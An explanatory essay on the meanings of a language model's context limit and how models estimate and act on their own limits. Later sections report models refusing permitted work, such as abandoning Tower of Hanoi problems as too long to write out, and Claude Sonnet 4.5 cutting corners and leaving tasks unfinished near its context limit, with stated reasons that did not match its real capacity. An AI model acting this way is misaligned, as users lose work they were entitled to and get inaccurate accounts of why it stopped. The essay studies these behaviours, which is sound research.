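### What to state along with an effective length

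An effective length means little without the model's version and settings, the task, the scoring method and the threshold. It also needs a description of the text around the evidence, the positions tested and the lengths tried. For Claude Mythos 5 on the breadth-first task, the record would look like this:

| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Claude Mythos 5, default sampling settings, average of five trials |
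| Task | GraphWalks breadth-first search, with nodes at exactly the given depth |
| Scoring | F1, with full marks for a correct empty answer |
| Threshold | 85 |
| Surrounding text | Other links in the same graph |
| Position of the evidence | Not reported |
| Lengths tested | 256K and 1M tokens |
| Result | Passed at 256K (91.1), failed at 1M (79.4) |

If only the task is changed to "parents", the result becomes "passed at 1M". Raising the threshold to 95 would make the model fail the breadth-first task at both lengths, so its recorded effective length would be below 256K.

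The missing position matters less in this test than in a needle test, because the model has to combine links from different parts of the list. When a test has a single piece of evidence, testers should report both the average score and the score at the worst position. The closest match to practical work is a test that uses the same kind of documents and questions, including any contradictions or near-duplicates those documents normally contain.

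## Which of these numbers is the true limit

A person who asks a model for its context limit usually wants one number rather than a table of test conditions, and an answer key would also be simpler with one number. To decide whether any of the five lengths should be that number, a tester first needs to know what makes a good answer-key entry.

### What a ground-truth fact should satisfy

Four requirements seem reasonable for a ground-truth fact, one that can serve as the correct answer in a key:

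- It has a definite value, so two careful people who look it up write down the same answer.
- Outsiders can check it, so the key doesn't rest on the developer's word alone.
- It stays the same while the model's weights stay the same, since a model can't have learned in training about something that changed afterward.
- It makes a difference to what the model does.

The developer's name is definite, public and stable, but it has little effect on how the model handles a task. It can still be used in a test made up only of questions, but not in a paired test, which compares the model's answer with its behavior.

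Whether a limit meets the stability requirement depends on what counts as the model. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a language model with its weights and architecture. They treat the tokenizer, prompts and other surrounding software as background conditions. By that standard, a limit that changes while the weights stay the same is a fact about the model's circumstances. But they regard the boundary as largely a convention. If every evaluation keeps a piece of that software fixed, it makes sense to count that piece as part of the model.

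Of the five lengths, the advertised length and the trained length can be ruled out first. The advertised length is a provider's claim about a limit, so it can be right or wrong only in comparison with some other number. The trained length describes how the model was trained, and models such as Llama 4 Scout keep functioning beyond it. The remaining candidates are the architectural maximum, the enforced cap and the effective length, though it may be that none of them is the one true limit.

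### The argument for the architectural maximum

1. A model's true limit belongs to the model, not to the service that runs it.
2. The model consists of its weights and architecture.
3. The architectural maximum depends only on the architecture.
4. Therefore, the architectural maximum is the true limit.

This works for GPT-2, which has a fixed position table, but it works badly for models with rotary encoding. Qwen3.8-27B has three defensible maximums with the same weights.

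A rotary model can compute an output for a list of tokens longer than the maximum its developers set for training, though the output may be poor. One could still count that maximum as part of the architecture, and Harding and Sharadin describe most language models in roughly this way, as functions that take lists of tokens shorter than a set maximum. But the limit would then be the trained length, not the architectural maximum.

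The argument also proves less than it seems to. When a tester fixes the questions, prompt and settings, the model's score at 128,000 tokens still depends on its weights and architecture. Effective length under fixed conditions is therefore as much a property of the model as its architectural maximum is.

### The argument for the enforced cap

1. A limit is a length that nobody can exceed.
2. When people use a model through a service, the length they can't exceed is the enforced cap.
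3. Anyone with access can measure it almost to the token.
4. Therefore, the enforced cap is the true limit.

The obvious objection to treating the cap as the true limit is that it is a property of the service, not the model. A provider can raise or lower it without changing the model's weights. US federal rules for bridges make a similar distinction. eCFR's *§ 650.305 Definitions* describes the "legal load" as the maximum that state law permits for each type of vehicle, which a legislature can raise without any change to the bridge.

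A defender can accept this and make the claim more specific. "200,000 tokens for an ordinary customer of this service today" is a definite limit that users must stay within and anyone with an account can check. This is a good reply, but the claim now depends on the service, the customer and the date as well as the model. A model with no information about those other three can't be expected to give the correct limit.

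### The argument for effective length

1. People ask about a limit because they want to know how much text they can give a model and still rely on the result.
2. The architecture and the cap don't tell them that.
3. A test of effective length does.
4. Therefore, effective length is the true limit.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes this view, describing the usable window as "a property measured on the work the model must perform". It cites LongSWE-Bench, which tests models on realistic problems in software repositories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 29 percent of them with 32,000 tokens of context but only 3 percent with 256,000, even though it accepted the longer input.

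The trouble is that a model has no single effective length. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B three tasks, with 30 trials of each at each length. The table shows how many trials it got right:

| Input length | Finding four needles | Naming the most common words | Following six linked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| 16K | 30 | 29 | 9 |
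| 28K | 30 | 27 | 10 |

At an 85 percent threshold, the effective length is at least 28K for the needle and common-word tasks, but between 2K and 16K for the linked steps. A user told only "28K" would trust the model with work it usually gets wrong, and one told only "2K" would split documents it could easily search whole. The larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B followed the steps correctly in every trial up to 28K, so the problem doesn't affect the whole model family.

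Verma recommends stating the task, the threshold and the test conditions, which makes the number definite and lets others check it. But the number is then a limit only under those conditions, not for the model in general, and people can easily leave the conditions out when they repeat it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, for instance, says that Llama 3.1 70B effectively uses only about 64K of the 128K context it was trained on, but doesn't name the task.

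### The argument that there is no single number

1. "Context limit" can mean the architectural maximum, the enforced cap or an effective length.
2. These are different facts, and their values can differ for the same model.
3. Nothing in the phrase makes one of them the right reading every time.
4. Therefore, a question about the limit has a correct answer only once it is clear which limit the question means.

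Saying that every number is right in some sense can look like an evasion to a tester, because a model could then hardly get the question wrong. People also often ask "How large is your context window?" and get a useful answer.

In ordinary conversation, someone who asks for a model's context limit normally wants the provider's figure. A model that answers "three million" is wrong on every reading of the question if none of its limits is that high. But the question's usual meaning doesn't make the other limits less real. The federal bridge rules have separate terms for the load that engineers calculate to be safe, the load that the law permits and the load shown on the sign. An inspector can use all three without deciding which is the bridge's true strength.

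The true limit could also be the smallest of these numbers, since a job fails once it exceeds any of them. Verma lists four conditions that a long input has to meet: the service accepts it, the hardware has enough memory, the model scores well enough, and the time and cost are acceptable. In one experiment, Qwen3-32B failed to start with a limit of 32K because the software estimated that there was memory for only about 12,208 tokens. It ran after Verma lowered the limit to 30K and let the software use more of the memory, and it then passed the six-step test at 28K.

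The smallest number is the one that matters in practice for a particular job. But it is also the least stable, because it depends on the task, the threshold, the service and the hardware.

### Five hard cases

Anthropic at first raised Claude Sonnet 4's window from 200,000 tokens to one million only for customers in its usage tier 4 or with custom limits, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 now processes up to one million tokens*. Other customers used a model with the same name, and presumably the same weights, but were still capped at 200,000. The architectural maximum, which outsiders don't know, would be the same for both groups. So would the effective length, but not everyone could measure it. If the model became unreliable at about 600,000 tokens on some task, a tester with the lower cap could only report an effective length of "at least 200,000".

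On April 30, 2026, Anthropic ended the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests over 200,000 tokens began to fail. If the cap is the model's own limit, both models lost four-fifths of their capacity that day, although nobody had changed them. Effective length has the opposite problem, because a good score at 600,000 tokens in April still described the model in May, when customers could no longer send requests that long on that service.

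A hypothetical model provides the strongest case for effective length. Suppose it accepts ten million tokens, as Meta advertises for Llama 4 Scout. It answers 95 percent of four-option questions correctly with inputs of up to 500,000 tokens, but only 25 percent, no better than guessing, from one million tokens on. The architectural maximum and the cap are both ten million, but neither figure helps someone with questions about a five-million-token document. Any accuracy threshold from 30 to 95 percent puts the effective length between 500,000 and one million tokens.

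Compaction complicates matters because it lets a model continue a job after the total text has exceeded the window. *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025) tested the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long searches of the web. The researchers ran it under three context limits and with three ways of managing the context:

| Method | Score at 32K | Score at 64K | Score at 128K |
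|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 9.0% | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Summaries | 10.0% | 25.3% | 31.6% |
| Sliding window | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

With a sliding window, which drops older material as the work goes on, the model did slightly better at 32K than it did at 128K without context management, and it could complete nearly all of its 100 permitted rounds. No single call could exceed 32K, but that cap was a poor guide to how long a job the model could do. Summaries, the method closest to compaction, raised the score at 32K by only one point, so a model that could continue a job didn't necessarily finish it well.

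These scores measure the model and its harness together. Harding and Sharadin suggest that when the software around a model becomes complex enough, it may be best to treat the two together as a new model. Reports of an effective length measured with a harness should then name the harness too.

*Cartridges* (2025) goes further, using a 484,000-token textbook to help a Llama model with a 128,000-token window translate. The researchers trained a compact representation of the book from smaller chunks, and the model used that instead of the text. It translated about as well as it did with a hand-picked 60,000-token version of the book in its window. The model thus used a book almost four times as long as its window, but it never took in all 484,000 tokens at once.

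People do something similar when they group items. *How should we measure chunks?* (Gilchrist, 2015) gives the example of the letters AWOLNASAMIA, which someone who knows the acronyms can remember as AWOL, NASA and MIA. That person now has three items to remember instead of eleven, but can't necessarily remember more items than before. A summary is a less reliable way to save space, because the details it leaves out may not be recoverable.

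The last case is a model that retrieves facts almost perfectly up to its cap but reasons poorly over them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to this in Zahn and Chana's tests, with nearly perfect lookups but poor results on questions that combined several facts. The cap of such a model is a good guide only for lookups, so its limit is clear only when the task is specified.

### Does a threshold make effective length less factual?

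An effective length depends on a threshold that somebody chose, but once that threshold is set, the length depends on the model. Similarly, engineers choose the standards for bridge load ratings, but the weight that meets each standard depends on the bridge. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Definition of Load Ratings* gives two ratings for the same bridge. The inventory rating is the load that can safely use the bridge indefinitely. The operating rating is the maximum permissible load, and unlimited use at that level will shorten the bridge's life.

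The federal definition also ties an operating rating to the load configuration that engineers used to calculate it, much as an effective length applies to one task.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because bridge engineers share a manual that defines "operating rating", while "effective length" has no agreed definition. RULER and NoLiMa use different thresholds for it. A common standard would make the numbers easier to compare, but no more factual.

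Psychologists also use a threshold to define human memory span, which is the longest list a person can repeat in the right order on half of all attempts. The result also depends on the test conditions. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, people can typically recall about seven items, but only about four when experimenters minimize the effects of long-term memory and grouping. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, researchers still dispute how to define and measure the underlying resource. A person's memory-span score is still a fact, provided the report identifies the test.

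The threshold matters little when a model's score falls steeply as the input gets longer, and a great deal when it falls slowly. In Verma's six-step test, Qwen3-8B's score fell steeply between 2K and 16K. Even allowing for the small number of trials, any threshold between 50 and 90 percent would put the effective length in that range. By contrast, Gradient's version of Llama 3 had an effective length of 16K or 64K on RULER, depending on the rule. A tester can show how much the threshold matters by reporting the range of thresholds that would give the same result.

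It is also possible to do without a threshold. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) proposes an "effective working set", which adds up how well a model uses each position in its window:

W = ∫₀ᶜ β(L) dL

Here C is the size of the window, and β(L) is the probability that the model effectively uses information at position L. Suppose one model with a million-token window uses everything in the first 400,000 tokens and nothing after that. Another with the same window has a 40 percent chance of using information at any position. Both have an effective working set of 400,000 tokens, but only the first can be trusted with a document of that length. The formula avoids the need for a threshold, but it doesn't show the length up to which a model is reliable. The result also still depends on the task, since a model may use the same passage well for one purpose and badly for another.

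Harding and Sharadin point out that how reliably a model must succeed before we credit it with an ability depends on the ability. For a harmful one, such as producing hate speech, a single success may be enough to cause concern. The required reliability also varies between tasks that involve long documents. A lawyer looking for every relevant clause needs a higher threshold than someone looking for a few good quotations, so they have no reason to agree on an effective length.

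### Competence and performance

A low score on a long input may also reflect the test more than the model. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who struggles with a long sentence that includes the words "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked." The speaker knows the grammar but can't keep track of all the parts at once.

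In this example, limited memory constrains performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats context length similarly, listing it with prompt format and output constraints among the things that can affect a model's performance. One could therefore argue that effective length is no evidence of what a model can really do.

That would be a mistake, because the question is about the constraint itself. Qwen3-8B could follow six linked steps at 2K, so it had the basic ability. It couldn't follow them reliably through 16K of text, and a user with that much text needs to know that.

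The distinction does matter when something other than length causes the failure. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and they warn against concluding that a system lacks this capacity because it failed. In an extreme example from Verma, Qwen3-8B solved 0.08 percent of a set of school math problems when its answers were limited to 8 tokens, and 93.18 percent when the limit was 1,024. A long-context test that allows too few output tokens could similarly understate a model's effective length.

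The format of a test can also affect some models more than others. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding ways of asking a question lowered scores, especially for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A complicated answer format might likewise reduce a small model's measured effective length more than a large one's, though they didn't study long inputs.

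Aids such as code also make it harder to say which number is the true limit. Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who can't solve a problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. The cup game is similar, because Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code. Their results measure how well the models track changes by reading, but a model that wrote a short program might track them perfectly over the same text. Both results are equally real, and a user who allows code should test with code.

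A passing score can also lead testers to overestimate how much text a model can use. A model might answer questions about a famous novel from what it learned in training, without using the copy in its context window. Its score would then stay high at any length.

### Do the tests measure one thing?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmarks support the claims that researchers base on them. They looked for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a model's capability is a construct, which researchers can't measure directly as they can a person's height. An enforced cap on context length is more like height, but long-context ability is a construct, so a tester has to show that a test measures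 it.

Verma's first retrieval test with several needles was partly measuring the needles' position. The model found all the needles in 25 percent of trials when there were four and in 85 percent when there were eight, though finding more needles shouldn't be easier. The eight-needle version had put more of its needles near the end of the text. Verma discarded the results and fixed the positions, after which the model found all four needles in every trial up to 28K.

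One check on construct validity is whether different tests of the same ability agree. Tests of long-context ability agree to some extent about which models are better. In *HELMET*, the needle test's rank correlation with practical tasks was as high as 0.8. But similar rankings don't establish a common limit, because two tests could put every model in the same order while one gave effective lengths around 16K tokens and the other around a million.

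Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. Of the articles, 78.2 percent defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8 percent of those definitions contested. Only 16 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues advise researchers to state which definition they are using when a term has several, and to measure each part of an ability separately when it has several parts. They accept that a combined score can be useful if no single measure is adequate.

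This advice supports separate effective lengths for retrieval, reasoning and other tasks. A combined figure such as RULER's is still reasonable for comparing models, but it is a poor guide when deciding how long a document to give a model.

### Which limit for which purpose

The position that there is no single number holds up best. Each of the other arguments can meet its main objection only by becoming more specific, and the result is then a claim about one kind of limit. All three are still sound for some purpose:

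| What someone wants to know | Limit that answers it | What the answer has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| How long an input the software can be set up for | Architectural maximum | The configuration file and any scaling |
| Whether a request will go through | Enforced cap | The service, the type of customer and the date |
| Whether to rely on the result | Effective length | The task, the threshold and the test conditions |

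A test of self-knowledge can use any of these limits if the question specifies which one, but they differ in how a model could learn them. Developers choose the architecture before training, so the architectural limit could appear in the training data. A service can include its cap in the request. Nobody can measure a model's effective length until training is over, so the model can only estimate it unless someone later supplies the result.

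## What models say and do about their own context limit

A model can be right or wrong about its capacity, the number of tokens it has already used, and its effective length on the current task. Suppose a model has a window of 200,000 tokens, has used 120,000 of them, and becomes unreliable at 90,000 on this kind of work. If it based its estimate only on capacity and tokens used, it would calculate that 80,000 tokens remained and continue, although its answers were already unreliable.

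To decide whether to finish a job or wrap it up, a model also needs to estimate how many more tokens the job will take. The job fits if

tokens still needed ≤ capacity − fill

If the job in this example needs another 60,000 tokens, it fits with 20,000 to spare. The model would stop too early if it estimated its capacity at 170,000 tokens, the tokens already used at 150,000, or the remaining work at 90,000. Any of these errors would produce the same behavior, so an early stop doesn't show that a model is wrong about the size of its window.

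### Where a stated limit can come from

Without tools, a language model can't look up its configuration file or the settings of the service that runs it. Any context limit it states must come from its pretraining text, its developer's fine-tuning examples, or the prompt.

Developers usually publish a model's limits after its training data end, so its training text mostly describes earlier models. In December 2023, a developer asked two OpenAI models about their context windows and posted the answers in a forum thread, *Assistant Model mismatch between context window and actual model being used*. GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 answered 4,000 tokens, although its window was 16,000. A preview version of GPT-4 answered 8,000, although its window was 128,000. Both answers matched the window sizes of the original GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

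This is one person's report about models that are now three years old. No one seems to have systematically asked current models for their window size and compared the answers with the documentation, although such a test would take little work.

The closest parallel is models' answers about the end date of their training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares these answers with the dates that developers have published. Eight models, from AI21, Anthropic, Cohere and Google, gave a date earlier than the published one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, answered September 2022, while Anthropic's date was April 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 answered April 2024 instead of January 2025.

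Training cutoff dates may be a special case, though. People keep writing about a month for years afterward, so a training set contains relatively little text about its own final months. That alone could lead a model to place its cutoff too early, and nothing similar would make it understate the size of its context window.

A model can also give the context limit of another company's product as its own. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* calls it "capabilities confusion" when a model claims abilities that another model has.

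Fine-tuning can correct such errors, because the developer knows the intended window by then and can train the model to state it. But the trained answer does not update when a service changes its cap. If Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer "one million", the answer would have become wrong when the company cut the model's cap to 200,000 tokens in April 2026.

How much each source can contribute depends on the quantity:

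| Quantity | Training text | Later fine-tuning | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Usually describes earlier models | Can teach the figure at release | Can state the cap in force |
| Fill | Can't contain the current figure | Can improve the model's estimates | Can state a running count |
| Effective length | May contain results for earlier models | Can teach results that the developer has measured | Can state results for a particular task |

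A number in the prompt is the most dependable source, but a model that repeats it shows only that it can read the prompt.

### The budget messages for two Claude models

Anthropic's service gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 a running count of their remaining context, a feature Anthropic calls "context awareness". According to Anthropic, the system prompt of every request gives the model a token budget of 200,000, the size of both models' context windows. After each tool call, the service adds an update in the form "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". The count includes images, and developers don't have to send or enable anything. The feature is meant to let a model plan a long job around the remaining space instead of guessing how much is left.

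Because the updates follow tool calls, a model in a conversation without tools receives its capacity but has to estimate how much of it has been used. Neither message gives an effective length, so a model with 165,000 tokens remaining has no information from the service about whether it will use them well.

No other Claude model receives these messages. Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, so only Haiku 4.5 still receives them there, though cloud companies that offer the models set their own retirement dates. For some other models, developers can set an explicit allowance through a beta feature called task budgets.

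Findings about Sonnet 4.5 may not apply to later models, because those work without a countdown. If Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answers that its window is one million tokens, the number came from its training or from what the developer or harness put in the prompt.

### How well models estimate their fill

Shao and colleagues tested whether models can judge how full their context is without such a count. They gave three models the same 50 inputs of varying length, asked each model how many tokens were in its context, and compared the estimates with the counts the providers reported.

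On the longer inputs, the models repeatedly guessed the same few values, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400 tokens. Shao and colleagues suspect that these values reflect examples of token counts in the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, while GPT-5.4 came closest of the three. One would expect such repeated guesses from a model that can distinguish a long input from a short one but can't count its tokens.

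In other runs, the researchers inserted a token count 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way through the input. These hints improved the estimates, and later hints helped more. Some of the improvement comes from having less text left to estimate. Suppose a model underestimates the length of any text by 40 percent, so it estimates a 20,000-token input at 12,000. If a hint at the 75 percent mark gives the count as 15,000, the model has to estimate only the last 5,000 tokens, which it puts at 3,000. Its answer rises to 18,000, though it judges length no better than before.

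In Shao and colleagues' main experiments, models edited their own context. The harness reminded the model to edit when it was 2,048 tokens short of the limit, instead of relying on the model's own estimates. In the web-research test, the harness also undid the last turn and tried again if a request was still too long.

The probe tested the models' estimates of how much of the context window they had used, but not their estimates of its total size. The results still bear on early stopping, because a model that underestimates its usage should run out of space unexpectedly rather than stop too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least, showed no sign of overestimating its usage in this probe.

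### Context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the fall of 2025, the coding company Cognition noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried as it approached the end of its context window, and named this behavior "context anxiety". The name is not evidence that the model feels anything.

Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports Cognition's finding that the model began to summarize its work and make quicker decisions near its context limit. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of space. It also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and was "very precise about these wrong estimates".

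The wrong estimates are puzzling because the budget messages give the exact number of tokens left after each tool call. The model may have been estimating between updates, or the messages may not have reached it in Cognition's setup.

Cognition responded by turning on the one-million-token window, then an Anthropic beta feature, while capping actual use at 200,000 tokens. The model returned to its normal behavior and stopped taking shortcuts. Anthropic's budget message matches the window available to the request, so it presumably now listed a budget of one million tokens. The same 150,000 tokens of text that had filled 75 percent of the window would then have filled 15 percent.

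This is the best evidence that a stated capacity can affect behavior, because Cognition changed the stated size while holding actual use to the same limit. But it comes from engineers adjusting their own product, not from a controlled experiment. It also doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 had been wrong about its capacity, since its window was 200,000 tokens before the change. The model did better work after the change, when the stated window was five times as large as the space it could use.

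Anthropic's engineers saw the same behavior, describing models that wrap up work too soon "as they approach what they believe is their context limit". With Sonnet 4.5, compaction wasn't enough to prevent this, so the engineers had to clear the window completely and start a fresh agent with a written handoff from the previous one.

Compaction also frees space but didn't solve the problem, which suggests that a shortage of space wasn't the whole cause. Anthropic attributes this to compaction keeping the same agent going on a shortened history instead of giving it a clean slate. The difference may matter partly because a model that is rushing when it writes the summary can mention the rush, and then read about it when it resumes work.

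In 2025, Anthropic also advised developers on how to use the prompt to keep a model from wrapping up early. In its sample prompt, Anthropic tells the model that the software will compact the context window automatically, so the model can keep working and shouldn't stop because of its token budget. Without that information, a model may have the exact size of its window but no indication that the job can continue beyond it, in which case wrapping up near the limit is sensible.

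Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behavior was gone when engineers ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the next large model, and that the resets had become "dead weight". The earlier account is a little more cautious, saying that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behavior.

The hurry may have disappeared with Opus 4.5 because it was a better model, or because it received no countdown. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Sonnet 4.5 receives the budget messages and Opus 4.5 doesn't, though this may not have been true when the engineers compared them. A developer could test the second explanation by adding similar messages to the prompts of a model that doesn't normally receive them.

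### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with a stack of disks on one of three pegs. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the length of the answer is known in advance. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twelve take 4,095.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 270 of these problems, with 2 to 12 disks, and asked them to write out every move. A judge model then searched the reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long or impractical to write in full. The researchers attributed a failure to context anxiety if the model abandoned the problem for that reason, and to a lack of capability if it tried and got the answer wrong.

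| Model | Failures blamed on lack of room | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that made context anxiety well known, has one of the lowest shares. This doesn't conflict with what Cognition and Anthropic reported, because they were describing long jobs in which the window gradually filled up, while this experiment is about the length of a single answer.

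The lower figures in the table may also be mostly false alarms. Igbinedion and colleagues compared their automatic detector with the judgments of three people on 50 samples. The detector wrongly flagged 21 percent of the samples without such a concern and missed 20 percent of those with one. A 21 percent false-alarm rate could by itself produce the shares for o4-mini, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini, but not those for Sonnet 3.7 or DeepSeek R1.

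On the largest problems, some of the models were right that the answer wouldn't fit. The paper puts one move at about 25 tokens for the Claude models, so 4,095 moves come to about 102,000 tokens, but the output cap for both Claude models was 64,000. For DeepSeek R1, at about 13 tokens a move, the answer would take some 53,000 of the 60,000 tokens allowed and leave fewer than 7,000 for reasoning. The paper nevertheless treats every problem as solvable within the limits. (It also reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2 percent of the 12-disk problems, which would be impossible at 25 tokens a move, so that figure may be too high.)

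These problems can't explain all the refusals. According to the paper's accuracy figures, about a third of Sonnet 3.7's failures were on problems with 12 disks. Even if length was the stated reason for all of those failures, it must also have been the stated reason for more than half of the failures on smaller problems, where the answer would have fit.

### Do models give up because they overestimate the length?

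Igbinedion and colleagues compared models' estimates of token use with the actual counts. The estimates were about 24 percent too high when the reasoning included concerns about length, and 19 percent too low when it didn't.

However, the models made these estimates after they had finished. The prompt showed each model its own solution and asked it to count the tokens in the final answer, excluding the reasoning. This is a different task from predicting a solution's length before writing it. If a model gave up after a few moves, it would have been counting a short fragment, and its error would reveal little about how long it had expected the full solution to be. Models also expressed concern about length more often on harder problems, so the difference between the two groups may partly reflect the difficulty of the problems.

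An error of 24 percent is also too small to make most of these answers seem too long to fit. At 13 tokens a move, a 10-disk solution takes about 13,300 tokens. A 24 percent overestimate would be about 16,500, still far below the cap of 60,000. To treat the answer as too long, a model would also have to greatly underestimate its output limit, or stop without comparing the answer with any limit.

The judge model is instructed to count statements that an answer would be "impractical" to write out, as well as statements that it would exceed a limit. Some of the counted statements may therefore reflect a preference for short answers rather than a mistake about the model's own capacity. For example, a model that objects to listing a thousand moves may have learned that users seldom want such lists.

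When a model expressed concern about length, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Correct answers were also 54 percent longer. In a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, accuracy was again lower, but correct answers were shorter. The largest grids needed about 7,000 tokens by the paper's estimate, so concern about running out of room was unfounded there.

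To see whether the behavior could change, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on correct solutions whose reasoning expressed no such concern. They trained it on even numbers of disks and tested it on odd ones:

| Disks | Concern about length, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 28% | 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
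| 7 | 63% | 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

With seven disks, concern about length fell by almost half, but the model got only one more answer right in 30. The solution takes 127 moves, or about 1,700 tokens, so a lack of space didn't cause the failures. The model mostly couldn't solve the problem, whatever reason it gave. A model's statement that it ran out of space is therefore weak evidence that a lack of space stopped it.

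### The opposite error

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found that models more often underestimate than overestimate how many tokens they need, which makes early stopping harder to explain. The study tested five models on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), questions that require searching for information, software repairs, and warehouse management.

The researchers first recorded each model doing a task without a budget limit. They then replayed the record up to each turn, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, estimates were too low more often than too high. (In the warehouse task, the budget consisted of money, time and storage space instead of tokens.)

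In runs that failed, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Their forecasts were imprecise even when given the amount already used. For successful runs, Claude Opus 4.7's range contained the true figure 46 percent of the time in Sokoban and 23 percent in the search task.

A model with this bias would tend to run out of context partway through a task. A message reporting its token budget can correct the model's estimate of how much context it has used, but not its estimate of how much the rest of the task will need.

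The results are compatible with those of Igbinedion and colleagues, whose models also guessed too low when they expressed no concern about length. But this study used small token budgets, 2,500 for Sokoban and 3,500 for the search task, so it can't show how models forecast their needs when a 200,000-token window is nearly full. It does count against the idea that language models are anxious about tokens in general.

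### When models choose to compact

If the model rather than the harness decides when to compact, the timing is another behavioral measure. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, gave four models a tool for replacing any part of their history with a summary. The tool archived the original text, which the models could retrieve.

The Nvidia researchers tested the model on 90 questions about US government finances, which require searching a large collection of documents, and on 22 machine-learning competitions. They set context budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. They gave the model a live indicator of its context usage, an instruction to consider compacting only at 85 percent, and a warning when space was running out.

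With that instruction, most of the models that used the tool waited until they were close to 85 percent. The researchers then removed it and recorded how full the budget was when each model first compacted:

| Model | Budget | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128K | Almost never compacted | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 128K | About 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256K | 83% | 40% |

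These are medians across tasks. For Opus 5.5, 16 percent of the budget is about 20,000 tokens, or 2 percent of the million-token window that Anthropic advertises. For Kimi K3, 29 percent is about 37,000 tokens. Removing the instruction had less effect on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

Devoto and colleagues also call this context anxiety. The term now covers hurrying near a limit, refusing to write a long answer, and summarizing while most of the context window is still free. A model could do any of these without the others, and the causes may differ.

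Opus 5.5 also showed behavior closer to the original meaning. With the instruction in place, it compacted in 4 percent of tasks, compared with 42 to 53 percent for the other models. At a budget of 64,000 tokens, it usually responded to the first warning by giving its final answer, while the others usually compacted and continued. Opus may have been ready to give some of those answers anyway. But at small budgets, it scored lower when it managed its own context than when the harness did, so stopping at the warning probably lost it some correct answers.

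Compacting early lowered some models' scores. At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the timing instruction than with the automatic harness, which compacted at 80 percent. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss. Devoto and colleagues caution that both sets of tasks are small, so minor differences may be due to chance.

A small context isn't a fault in itself. With a 32,000-token budget, Kimi processed 41 percent fewer input tokens when it managed its own context, and it scored 43 percent, compared with 41 percent when it didn't. In a coding test by Shao and colleagues, the larger of two Qwen models more often edited its context, which typically peaked at 17,600 of 32,000 tokens. The smaller model's context peaked at 30,200 tokens, and the model made no edits in half of the tasks.

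### Why a model might compact early

One explanation is that the model underestimates its capacity. If it mistook a 128,000-token budget for a 32,000-token one, compacting at 20,000 tokens would be reasonable. Cognition's remedy shows that the stated size can matter, at least for Sonnet 4.5. But Devoto and colleagues' models had a live indicator of how full the budget was, so they didn't have to guess. A model could ignore the indicator and act on a smaller window it remembered from training, but then the timing instruction should have made little difference. Instead, the instruction moved Kimi's first compaction from 29 to 84 percent, which suggests that the model could use the indicator when it had a reason to.

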